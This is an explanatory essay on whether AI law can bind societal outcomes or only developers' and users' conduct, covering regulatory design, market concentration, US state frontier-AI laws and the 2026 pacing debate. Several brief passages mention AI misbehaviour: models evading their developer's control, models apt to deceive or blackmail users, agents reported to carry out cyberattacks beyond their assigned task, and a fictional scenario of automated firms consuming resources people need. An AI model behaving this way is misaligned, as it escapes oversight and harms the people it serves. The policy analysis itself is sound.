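# Whether AI governance can reach societal outcomes or only the conduct of developers and users

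## What it means for a rule to aim at conduct or at an outcome

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions through which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments can easily turn some of their goals into orders. For example, lawmakers can require a company to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and an inspector can later ask for the test records. Lawmakers may also want economic and political power to stay dispersed, but it is much less clear whom they could order to ensure that. Power could become more concentrated even if every company in the industry passed every inspection.

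That worry is already part of the legislative debate. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for US policymakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They list the fear that AI will automate jobs and concentrate wealth and power in a few private hands among the harms such bills might address. They advise lawmakers to identify, as precisely as possible, both the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. This is feasible for a deepfake, since somebody made it and some platform carries it, but hard for concentrated power. The primer divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and nobody at any one stage decides alone how power is spread across the rest.

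The debate involves three roles. Developers build AI models, deployers use them, and affected parties bear the effects, often without using the model or knowing that it exists. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes a case involving all three. US health systems and insurers (the deployers) used an algorithm that someone else (the developer) had built to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. The patients (the affected parties) did not use the software themselves. The algorithm estimated their needs from their past health costs. Black patients had generated lower costs than other patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were, and it cut the number of Black patients picked out for the programme by more than half.

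### The form of a rule

Legal scholars usually sort rules by how they apply to a company. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides any organisation's activity into three stages, which are planning, acting and producing outputs. Outputs include the goods the organisation sells and its side effects on others, such as pollution or worker injuries. A regulator can intervene at any of these stages, and the stage it chooses determines the form of the rule.

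A rule that applies at the acting stage prescribes a technology or a series of steps. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation. It is one kind of conduct rule, which is any rule that requires or forbids specified acts by an identified person or company. Examples of conduct rules include "run this test before release" and "do not sell this model to that buyer".

A performance standard applies at the output stage. It sets a level that the company must reach and lets the company choose how. Coglianese and Lazer's example is a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, which a factory may meet with better ventilation, a different process or a substitute for the chemical. A similar standard for AI might require a model to refuse at least 99 of every 100 requests for help with building a weapon, but let the developer choose the training method.

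A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. The company must assess its own risks, plan against them and document what it did. For example, since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to chart every stage of production, identify what could contaminate the food at each one, and find the points where they can control the hazard. For each point, the processor sets its own limit, monitors it, decides in advance what to do when a reading exceeds it, and keeps records. The department does not approve the plan beforehand, but it can inspect the plan and the records, take samples, and later find the processor in violation if the plan was inadequate or spoiled food left the plant.

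Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance standards need a government that can measure outputs at reasonable cost. Technology-based rules need an industry whose firms are similar and whose methods are stable, because otherwise the prescribed method will suit some firms badly and go out of date. The case for management-based rules is strongest where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ, since the firms know far more than the regulator does. AI development arguably fits that description well, because its methods change from year to year and there is no settled measure of how much danger a model adds to the world.

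While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Kaminski found that AI laws and proposals on both sides of the Atlantic were converging on the impact assessment, in which a company examines the risks of its own system, reduces them and documents the process. Companies supervised much of this themselves, and with some exceptions the laws did not use bans or formal licences, an approach Kaminski calls risk regulation "lite".

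The weakness of a planning duty is that a firm may never carry out its plan, and Coglianese and Lazer use algebra to work out when this will happen. Let C be the cost of planning to the firm, M the firm's net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and E(M) the value of M that the firm expects before it does any planning.

- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any rule.
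- If E(M) is less than C but M turns out positive, an order to plan is enough. Once the firm has studied the problem, it finds that acting pays.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then shelves the plan, so the regulator has to enforce the follow-through. Firms that foresee this have a reason to skip the planning, or to hide what they found.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the regulator has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation.

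A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the second case. It requires heavy users to draw up plans for using less but doesn't require them to follow the plans. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This kind of success depends on private and public interests overlapping. They would not overlap in a plan by an AI developer to hold down its own market share, which almost certainly belongs in the last case. The regulator would have to know what the developer should do and force it to comply.

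### One company or the whole of society

The form of a rule does not determine the level at which its result is measured. The phrase "outcome-based regulation" tends to blur form and level. It usually means a performance standard, which sets a result that one company must reach, such as a limit on a plant's emissions, its workers' exposure to a hazard, or a product's error rate. A society-wide outcome, such as the level of employment or the concentration of a market, cannot be measured from any single actor's record.

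Suppose that a law allows hiring software to wrongly reject at most one qualified applicant in twenty, and that a city's twenty employers all use software that wrongly rejects exactly that share. If each employer uses different software and the errors are unrelated, a qualified person rejected by one firm will almost certainly be accepted by the next. If all twenty use the same program, it rejects the same applicants everywhere, and one qualified person in twenty cannot find work in the city. Each employer's record is the same in both situations, so an inspector who checked every firm against the performance standard could not tell the two situations apart.

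Tradeable pollution permits come closest to joining the two levels, because the government can fix a total for a whole industry and let firms trade shares of it. But as Coglianese and Lazer point out, the regulator still enforces the scheme by measuring each firm's performance and checking that it holds enough permits. Somebody therefore has to divide the total among individual firms, which is possible for tonnes of a pollutant, but there is no obvious way to do it for the health of democratic institutions.

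A management-based rule can also require a company to consider, in its risk assessment, effects on society far beyond its own customers. The EU's AI Act does something like this for what it calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The company's duty is still to assess the risk and take the measures that follow, and it can fulfil that duty whether society ends up better or worse off.

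### Purpose, trigger, duty and measure

Much of the disagreement over what AI law can reach comes from treating a law as if it had a single aim. It helps to separate four parts: the lawmakers' purpose in passing the law, the event that triggers a duty, the duty itself, and the measure of the law's success.

US merger control, for example, is meant to preserve competition across a whole market, but it applies to individual transactions. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Announces New HSR Notification Thresholds for 2026* (2026), a deal worth more than $133.9 million needs advance notification if the parties are also large enough, and a deal above $535.5 million needs it whatever their size. The parties must file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days before closing. A company that skips this risks a penalty of up to $53,088 a day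 for the missing filing, even if the deal did competition no harm.

The table sets this beside two of Coglianese and Lazer's cases. The last column gives what an evaluator would naturally look at.

| Law | Purpose | Trigger | Duty | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notification | Competitive markets | A large enough transaction | File and wait 30 days | How competitive the market remains |
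| US workplace rule on hazardous chemicals | Workers safe from chemical accidents | Holding more than a set amount of a listed chemical | Analyse hazards, write procedures, audit every three years | Accidents and injuries |
| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals | Less use of toxic substances | Using large quantities of them | Draw up a reduction plan and have it certified | Quantity of toxic chemicals in use |

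The duty does not repeat the purpose in any of these laws, and two laws with different purposes can impose nearly the same duty. The workplace rule on chemicals is meant to protect employees, while a separate US Environmental Protection Agency rule is meant to protect the wider public from accidental releases. The two overlap so heavily that a firm can satisfy both with one management system, and someone who read only the duties could not tell which purpose lay behind them.

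Some AI legislation already translates a concern about outcomes into rules about conduct. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Curl and Rozenshtein describe as an early attempt to deal with AI's economic effects, extended artists' rights over the commercial use of their identity to cover AI-generated voices. The concern was livelihoods across the entertainment industry, but the rule governs one person's imitation of another's voice. A law can therefore have a society-wide purpose and contain only conduct rules. The purpose alone is no evidence that the law will achieve it, because success depends on whether the acts it governs drive the outcome.

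### Measuring concentration

One might suspect that society-wide outcomes escape the law because they are vague. Market concentration is a useful test, because it has a precise and long-established measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one firm's share in per cent. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. As the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains, the figure approaches zero in a market of many small firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. The agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that.

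In an imaginary market with five AI developers, each holding 20%, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000, which is already highly concentrated by the official standard. If one developer brings out a better product and grows to 60% while the other four shrink to 10% each, the index doubles to 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000, though nobody has broken a rule. The FTC says that winning a monopoly through superior products, innovation or business acumen is legal. Courts do look at whether a firm has lasting market power, which they rarely find below a 50% share, but then they ask whether it gained or kept that position by improper conduct. In the Microsoft case, the improper conduct included bundling its browser with Windows and making rival browsers technically difficult to use. The settlement also dealt with conduct, since Microsoft agreed to end certain practices.

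If two of the original five developers merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points, to 2,800. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that it and the FTC issued in 2023, a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800, is presumed illegal, though the companies can rebut the presumption. The FTC confirmed in 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect. The 800-point increase by merger is therefore presumed illegal, while the 2,000-point increase by growth is lawful, even though it reduces dispersion more. Unlike growth, a merger is a particular act that an authority can stop.

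The index depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the market, and the threshold for "highly concentrated" is a matter of judgement. The agencies set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The index also covers only market shares, so it would miss a developer whose influence came through political access or military contracts. Despite these limits, it is better than any measure available for most other conditions that worry people about AI.

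### The instruments and the positions

Three legal instruments come up repeatedly in proposals for AI. Licensing prohibits an activity, such as releasing a model above a certain capability, without prior permission from an authority. Incident reporting has developers or deployers notify an authority when an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm compensate the person who suffered it. Each starts from an event involving an identifiable party (an application, an incident, an injury), so it is an open question whether any of them can address gradual changes in society.

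People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what they imply for AI law. Some argue that AI rules can only bind the conduct of developers and users, and that a legal duty to produce a state of society would fall on nobody. Others reply that this leaves out the effects that matter most, and they want legal targets for those effects in their own right. Their examples include structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition and would remain if any one actor behaved differently, and societal harm, which damages interests that everyone shares. A third group takes the outcomes just as seriously but would pursue them through taxation, competition policy, labour law and other general public policy, leaving AI law to deal with AI systems.

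## The case that AI rules can bind only conduct

The claim that AI rules can bind only conduct is about how legal duties work, so even someone very worried about jobs or democracy can hold it. A legal duty needs a person or company that has to obey it. That person or company must be able to find out in advance what the duty requires and must control whether they comply. A court or inspector must be able to show any failure to comply.

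An order to test a model before release meets all these conditions. The developer knows what to do and can do it with its own staff, and a regulator can check whether it has the test records.

If a statute forbade AI developers to let a state's unemployment rate rise above 6%, their lawyers could not tell them how to comply. Raising prices, refusing to sell to call centres and slowing research might each help or do nothing, depending on what rivals, employers and the central bank did later in the year. For the same reason, no developer would control the result.

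Proving that any one developer caused a societal outcome would be harder still. Suppose five developers sell much the same product, unemployment reaches 7%, and everyone agrees that AI caused one percentage point of that. If any one of the five had left the market, its customers would have bought from the other four, and unemployment would still have reached 7%. Each developer could truthfully tell the court that its own conduct made no difference, even though the five together caused the extra unemployment.

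A legislature could avoid the problem of proof by fining all five developers whenever the rate passed 6%. But a developer that had turned away the call centres would then pay the same as one that had sought their business, so neither would have much reason to be careful. The fine would work like a tax on being in the industry. Such a tax may be a good idea, but developers would owe it whether or not they had broken a rule.

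American lawmakers have faced milder versions of these problems in writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria concern who the law covers, not what they must do, but they reflect the same need for advance knowledge and proof.

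New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a related complaint when she signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law.

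### Whose conduct?

People who accept that AI rules can bind only conduct still disagree about whose conduct the law should regulate. The main candidates are the people and businesses that use AI, the developers of particular models, and large AI companies as a whole.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, favour rules on uses and their impacts. A program that only scores people raises much the same concerns about fairness and transparency whether it scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants. The concerns about a general-purpose model vary with its use, from unsuitable content in children's stories to leaked client information in legal drafting and security holes in code. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are a poor guide to most harms.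 Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow. They also want regulators to examine the whole chain of actors behind a risky use, not only the AI system.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that use-based rules can be the most burdensome of all, because so many people use AI in so many ways. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert.

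Their other objection is that users generally have little ability to detect or control a tendency such as deceiving people, which may form while the developer is training the model. Imposing a duty on users makes little sense if the model is apt to blackmail them.

Model-based rules put the duty on whoever develops a model with certain properties. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks the longer it computes before answering. It came with a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost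 certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

They also list questions that lawyers would have to settle before anyone could count the operations. Does the total include computing used to produce artificial training data, or used in a failed training run? If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, does the law cover the successor too? In an earlier summary of workshops on frontier AI regulation, Toner and Fist warned that a threshold would encourage creative accounting, much as people split up large transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which US financial institutions must report them.

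If dangerous behaviour itself triggered the law, the arithmetic would be unnecessary. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such behaviour in their models, because finding it could bring them under the law. Coglianese and Lazer described a similar incentive in firms that expect a regulator to enforce whatever their planning turns up.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. The list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models do, and legislators without technical training can keep track of it. A high threshold also exempts start-ups.

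Those who would regulate AI companies rather than individual models argue mainly that a company can create dangers that are not properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded algorithm, an insider might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models that are harmless separately might also be dangerous in combination, for example if one can act with great autonomy and the other can provide instructions for making a biological weapon. A law aimed at the company could require it to report regularly on new capabilities in anything it is building, without defining what counts as a new model.

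Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has already shipped does not usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later. US law therefore regulates medicines product by product and many financial institutions as institutions. The duties on AI companies could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these.

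A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Courts and regulators have long experience of treating such subsidiaries as a single company, and so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that regulating the largest companies would then still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining developers.

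Company-based rules could cover most of what a developer does, including how it governs itself, but nothing outside the company. In the unemployment example, a regulator could examine every process inside all five developers and find nothing wrong.

### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their shared core template, which combines a test based on the model with one based on the company. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

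Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the threshold by splitting itself up. The definition also includes any later training that modifies the model in the total, which settles one dispute about counting, but it doesn't mention the computing used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a similar mixture as a possible intermediate step, with a trigger based partly on the model and duties covering the company's wider practices.

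The definition of harm matters most for society-wide outcomes. California's SB 53, the amended New York act as the New York State Senate (2026) published it, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* all use the same one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

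- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Since all three laws require a single incident, gradual harm falls outside the definition however large it grows. A model that contributed to one death a week would pass 50 deaths within a year without meeting the test. If AI cost 100,000 people $20,000 a year each in wages, the annual loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but it would not come from a single incident, and lost wages might not count as property damage anyway.

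Deleting the word "single" would still leave out most society-wide harms, because the model must also have done something on a specified list. A company that installs an AI system and dismisses 10,000 people the same morning has caused a sudden event, but the model has not helped with a weapon, attacked anyone or escaped control. The California and New York laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, which matters to people who fear that AI will concentrate power in government.

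Supporters of the conduct view can cite this definition as an example of how legislators write when they need something a prosecutor can prove. That is weak evidence, since the legislators may have had other dangers in mind. Toner and Fist had already noted that rules for frontier AI would neglect job displacement, discrimination and disinformation because these harms did not mainly come from the most advanced systems. That reason looks weaker for job displacement if Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is right that frontier systems may soon automate many kinds of knowledge work.

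The central duty in all three states is management-based. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from its internal use of the model. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, avoid misleading statements about risk, and notify the state of serious incidents.

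The developer sets its own danger thresholds and safeguards. If it breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Its act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, so the problem of proof in the unemployment example could also arise after a catastrophe.

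In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Under the state laws, a developer could indeed comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. New York's bill originally came closer to what ARI wants. The version introduced in 2025 required a developer's protocol to specify reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". The amended act contains no such phrase.

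ARI wants the government to set binding standards, require tests before release, and have a defined procedure for halting deployment of dangerous models. It argues that developers cannot be trusted to write their own rules, because each of the three leading ones has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for a federal law, so its charge warrants some caution. Even if the charge is correct, it is consistent with the conduct view, because a requirement of adequate safeguards would still be a company's duty concerning its own products. The criticism shows that existing laws require much less than conduct rules could.

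Even the present duties are hard to enforce unless someone checks compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have required yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The enacted law does not require audits. New York dropped audits too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

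Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The details are clearest in an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires yearly audits starting in 2028. Under that version, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosures. This should make it easier to prove that a developer broke its own rules, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether those rules were good enough.

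### Legitimacy

Some people would object to society-wide targets even if a court could enforce them, because people disagree about what a good society is. One voter might accept great concentrations of wealth in exchange for faster medical progress, and another might refuse that trade however fast the progress. A state that writes either preference into law imposes it on everyone who rejects it. General rules against fraud, theft or recklessness let both voters pursue their different ends under the same law.

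Ball draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between nomocratic structures, which rest on processes, and teleocratic ones, which rest on goals. He wants a process for governing frontier AI, and compares the task to designing a constitution, which sets out how people will solve problems and settle disputes without specifying a particular goal. Under his proposal, developers could choose to submit to competing private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. If one of these bodies certified that a developer had met a heightened standard of care, the developer would get some protection from lawsuits. He and Ramakrishnan also warn that any rule written today about the best way to use AI will build in today's assumptions about how the world should work, and may outlaw better ideas by accident.

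Ball's scheme does have goals, however, mainly to prevent physical harm and the loss of property. His list of useful safeguards also includes giving the government and the public information on how people use models, so that they can analyse the labour market. His approach would therefore allow the state to monitor employment, which is very different from ordering a company to maintain it.

Critics can reply that legislatures already set goals for the state of society. The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and clean-air laws limit how much pollution the air may contain. People argue about the right levels, but elected representatives chose the goals and can change them, which is how democracies usually deal with disagreement.

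Merger law already depends on a contested judgement about how concentrated a market should be, and the official threshold has changed more than once. This weakens a reply that a defender might make, that nearly everybody wants stable prices and clean air while the proper distribution of power is far more contested.

The reply seems to succeed against the argument from legitimacy. It is much weaker against the argument about duties, because Congress gave the inflation goal to a public body that has the means to pursue it. The central bank has to answer for high inflation and can raise interest rates, but supermarkets face no fines for it. Likewise, a clean air target binds a factory only once some authority has turned it into a limit for that factory.

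### What would refute the position

The claim that no company can owe a duty to produce a particular state of society would be wrong if a legislature enacted such a duty and it worked. For the duty to work, the company would have to be able to learn in advance what to do, and a court would have to be able to find a breach from the state of society, without identifying a particular act that the law had forbidden.

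The most likely way for AI rules to bind a societal outcome is to divide a society-wide total into shares for individual companies, as permit schemes do for pollution. If researchers found a reliable way to measure how many jobs each developer's models displaced, a legislature could try the same with employment. The claim that rules bind only conduct would become true by definition if its defenders answered every possible example by calling each share a performance standard for one company. Lawmakers could then learn nothing from the claim about what they can achieve.

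Some people make the broader claim that society-wide targets have no useful place in AI law. Refuting it would take only one case in which conduct rules alone failed and a public body with a legal target then tightened the rules on companies until the outcome improved.

The argument also depends on how many companies there are. In the unemployment example, each developer could deny responsibility because its customers could have bought from four others. If a single developer supplied nearly the whole market, its decisions about prices and customers might change employment on their own, and a court would have a much better chance of tracing the effect. The case against outcome duties is therefore weakest where one company dominates, the situation that people worried about concentrated power most want to prevent.

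## The case that society-wide effects need legal targets of their own

A technology can do harm even if it works as designed and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of Europe's railways in 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but on this account they could have contributed to the war without any malfunction or breach of the law.

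Analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one person who should have behaved differently, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions. They assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved differently, which gives a simple test for structural risk. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

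Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it had only defensive aims. Any resulting war might not involve AI systems. They see similar mechanisms in the economy, where AI could favour big companies by making large-scale production more profitable, or make replacing workers with machines more attractive.

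Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

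The crash was therefore partly an accident and partly a result of incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues that any risk can be viewed structurally, and that it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. This means lawmakers cannot put the structural risks in one statute and the rest in another. They can only ask how much of a given risk comes from incentives and whether a law could change those incentives.

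*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms by who is accountable for them, starting with whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, it calls the problem "diffusion of responsibility". Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage that time.

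They also tell a fictional story about companies that automate their management. Firms that keep human workers fall behind on price and speed, so almost every firm either automates or closes. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers and begin to use up resources that people need to live. A single firm that refused to automate would have changed what happened to itself, but not the outcome for society.

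Companies also have little financial reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly across everyone. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt argues that AI developers face strong pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to pay for the harm their systems do to society. A safeguard might cost a developer $10 million and spare 100 million people a loss of $1 each. Society would gain a net $90 million, but the developer would be $10 million worse off than a rival that skipped the safeguard.

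### A rule that binds everyone

Rules about companies' conduct might remove a risk that no single company can remove. The test changes only one actor's behaviour, whereas a law can change everyone's at once.

If Uber's engineers had kept the emergency brake on while their rivals switched theirs off, Uber's car might have looked worse than the others. If a law had required every company to keep the brake on, none would have gained by turning it off. Such a law would have been an ordinary conduct rule, easy to understand and inspect, and it would have removed one of the structural causes of the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept this, and write that legislatures, agencies and courts within a country often change structural pressures through regulation and liability that all the actors know about. They think the biggest practical obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence.

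The same reasoning applies to the unemployment example. Banning all five developers from selling to call centres would probably have some effect, though it might be a very bad policy. A court would only have to establish who had made a forbidden sale, not which developer had caused the unemployment.

The structural argument therefore mainly counts against relying on voluntary restraint. Lawmakers still have to know which acts to regulate and write a rule that covers everyone whose behaviour matters. The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI development illustrates the problem of coverage.

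### The dispute over pace in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy applies the structural test, since a pause by one developer does little for safety if an equally advanced rival carries on.

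Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his view had become firmer because companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

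Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would later seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious difficulty, because regulators are generally suspicious of agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A statute requiring the same restraint from all of them would avoid that problem.

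Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." But neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

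Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

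He called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that is three months ahead loses nearly half its lead if it delays by six weeks, and a third such delay would put it behind. If a law delayed every developer by six weeks, the gap would stay at three months.

The legislation Amodei proposed would impose a longer wait on every developer at or near the frontier. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an authority could extend the period. They would also have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before its general release. Authorities could block training or deployment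 if a model failed to meet safety standards appropriate to its capabilities or posed risks unacceptable to society.

Most of this regulates conduct. A developer can count 60 days, and an inspector can check when it started using the model. But the authority must make a judgement about society as a whole when it decides which risks society cannot accept and when 90 days is too short. The developer would have to obey those decisions, though it would have no duty to ensure that society is safe.

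Legislation would also make restraint easier to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It accepts that the company did move something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. It also objects that the 14-day wait exempts safety research, and that Anthropic decides for itself what qualifies. Evaluators with a legal right of access could check both the dates and the exemptions.

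Voluntary action may have more influence than the one-actor test suggests, because other companies react to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that example can work this way, but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Anyone applying the test should therefore ask how rivals would respond to one company's change before assuming they would carry on as before.

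Even a statute would bind only the companies within its jurisdiction. If every American developer waited 90 days and Chinese developers did not, the United States would be in much the same position as a single company that slowed down alone. Amodei would address this partly by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Zwetsloot and Dafoe regard structural problems between countries as harder than domestic ones because no overarching authority can impose a common rule. States would need to agree on the problem and on where to draw the line, and they would need ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that governments have sometimes managed this, for example in the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer.

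### Harm from lawful acts

The pacing debate concerns an act that lawmakers can at least identify. Conduct rules have a more serious weakness when each act is lawful and seems harmless, and the damage comes only from how many such acts there are or how they interact.

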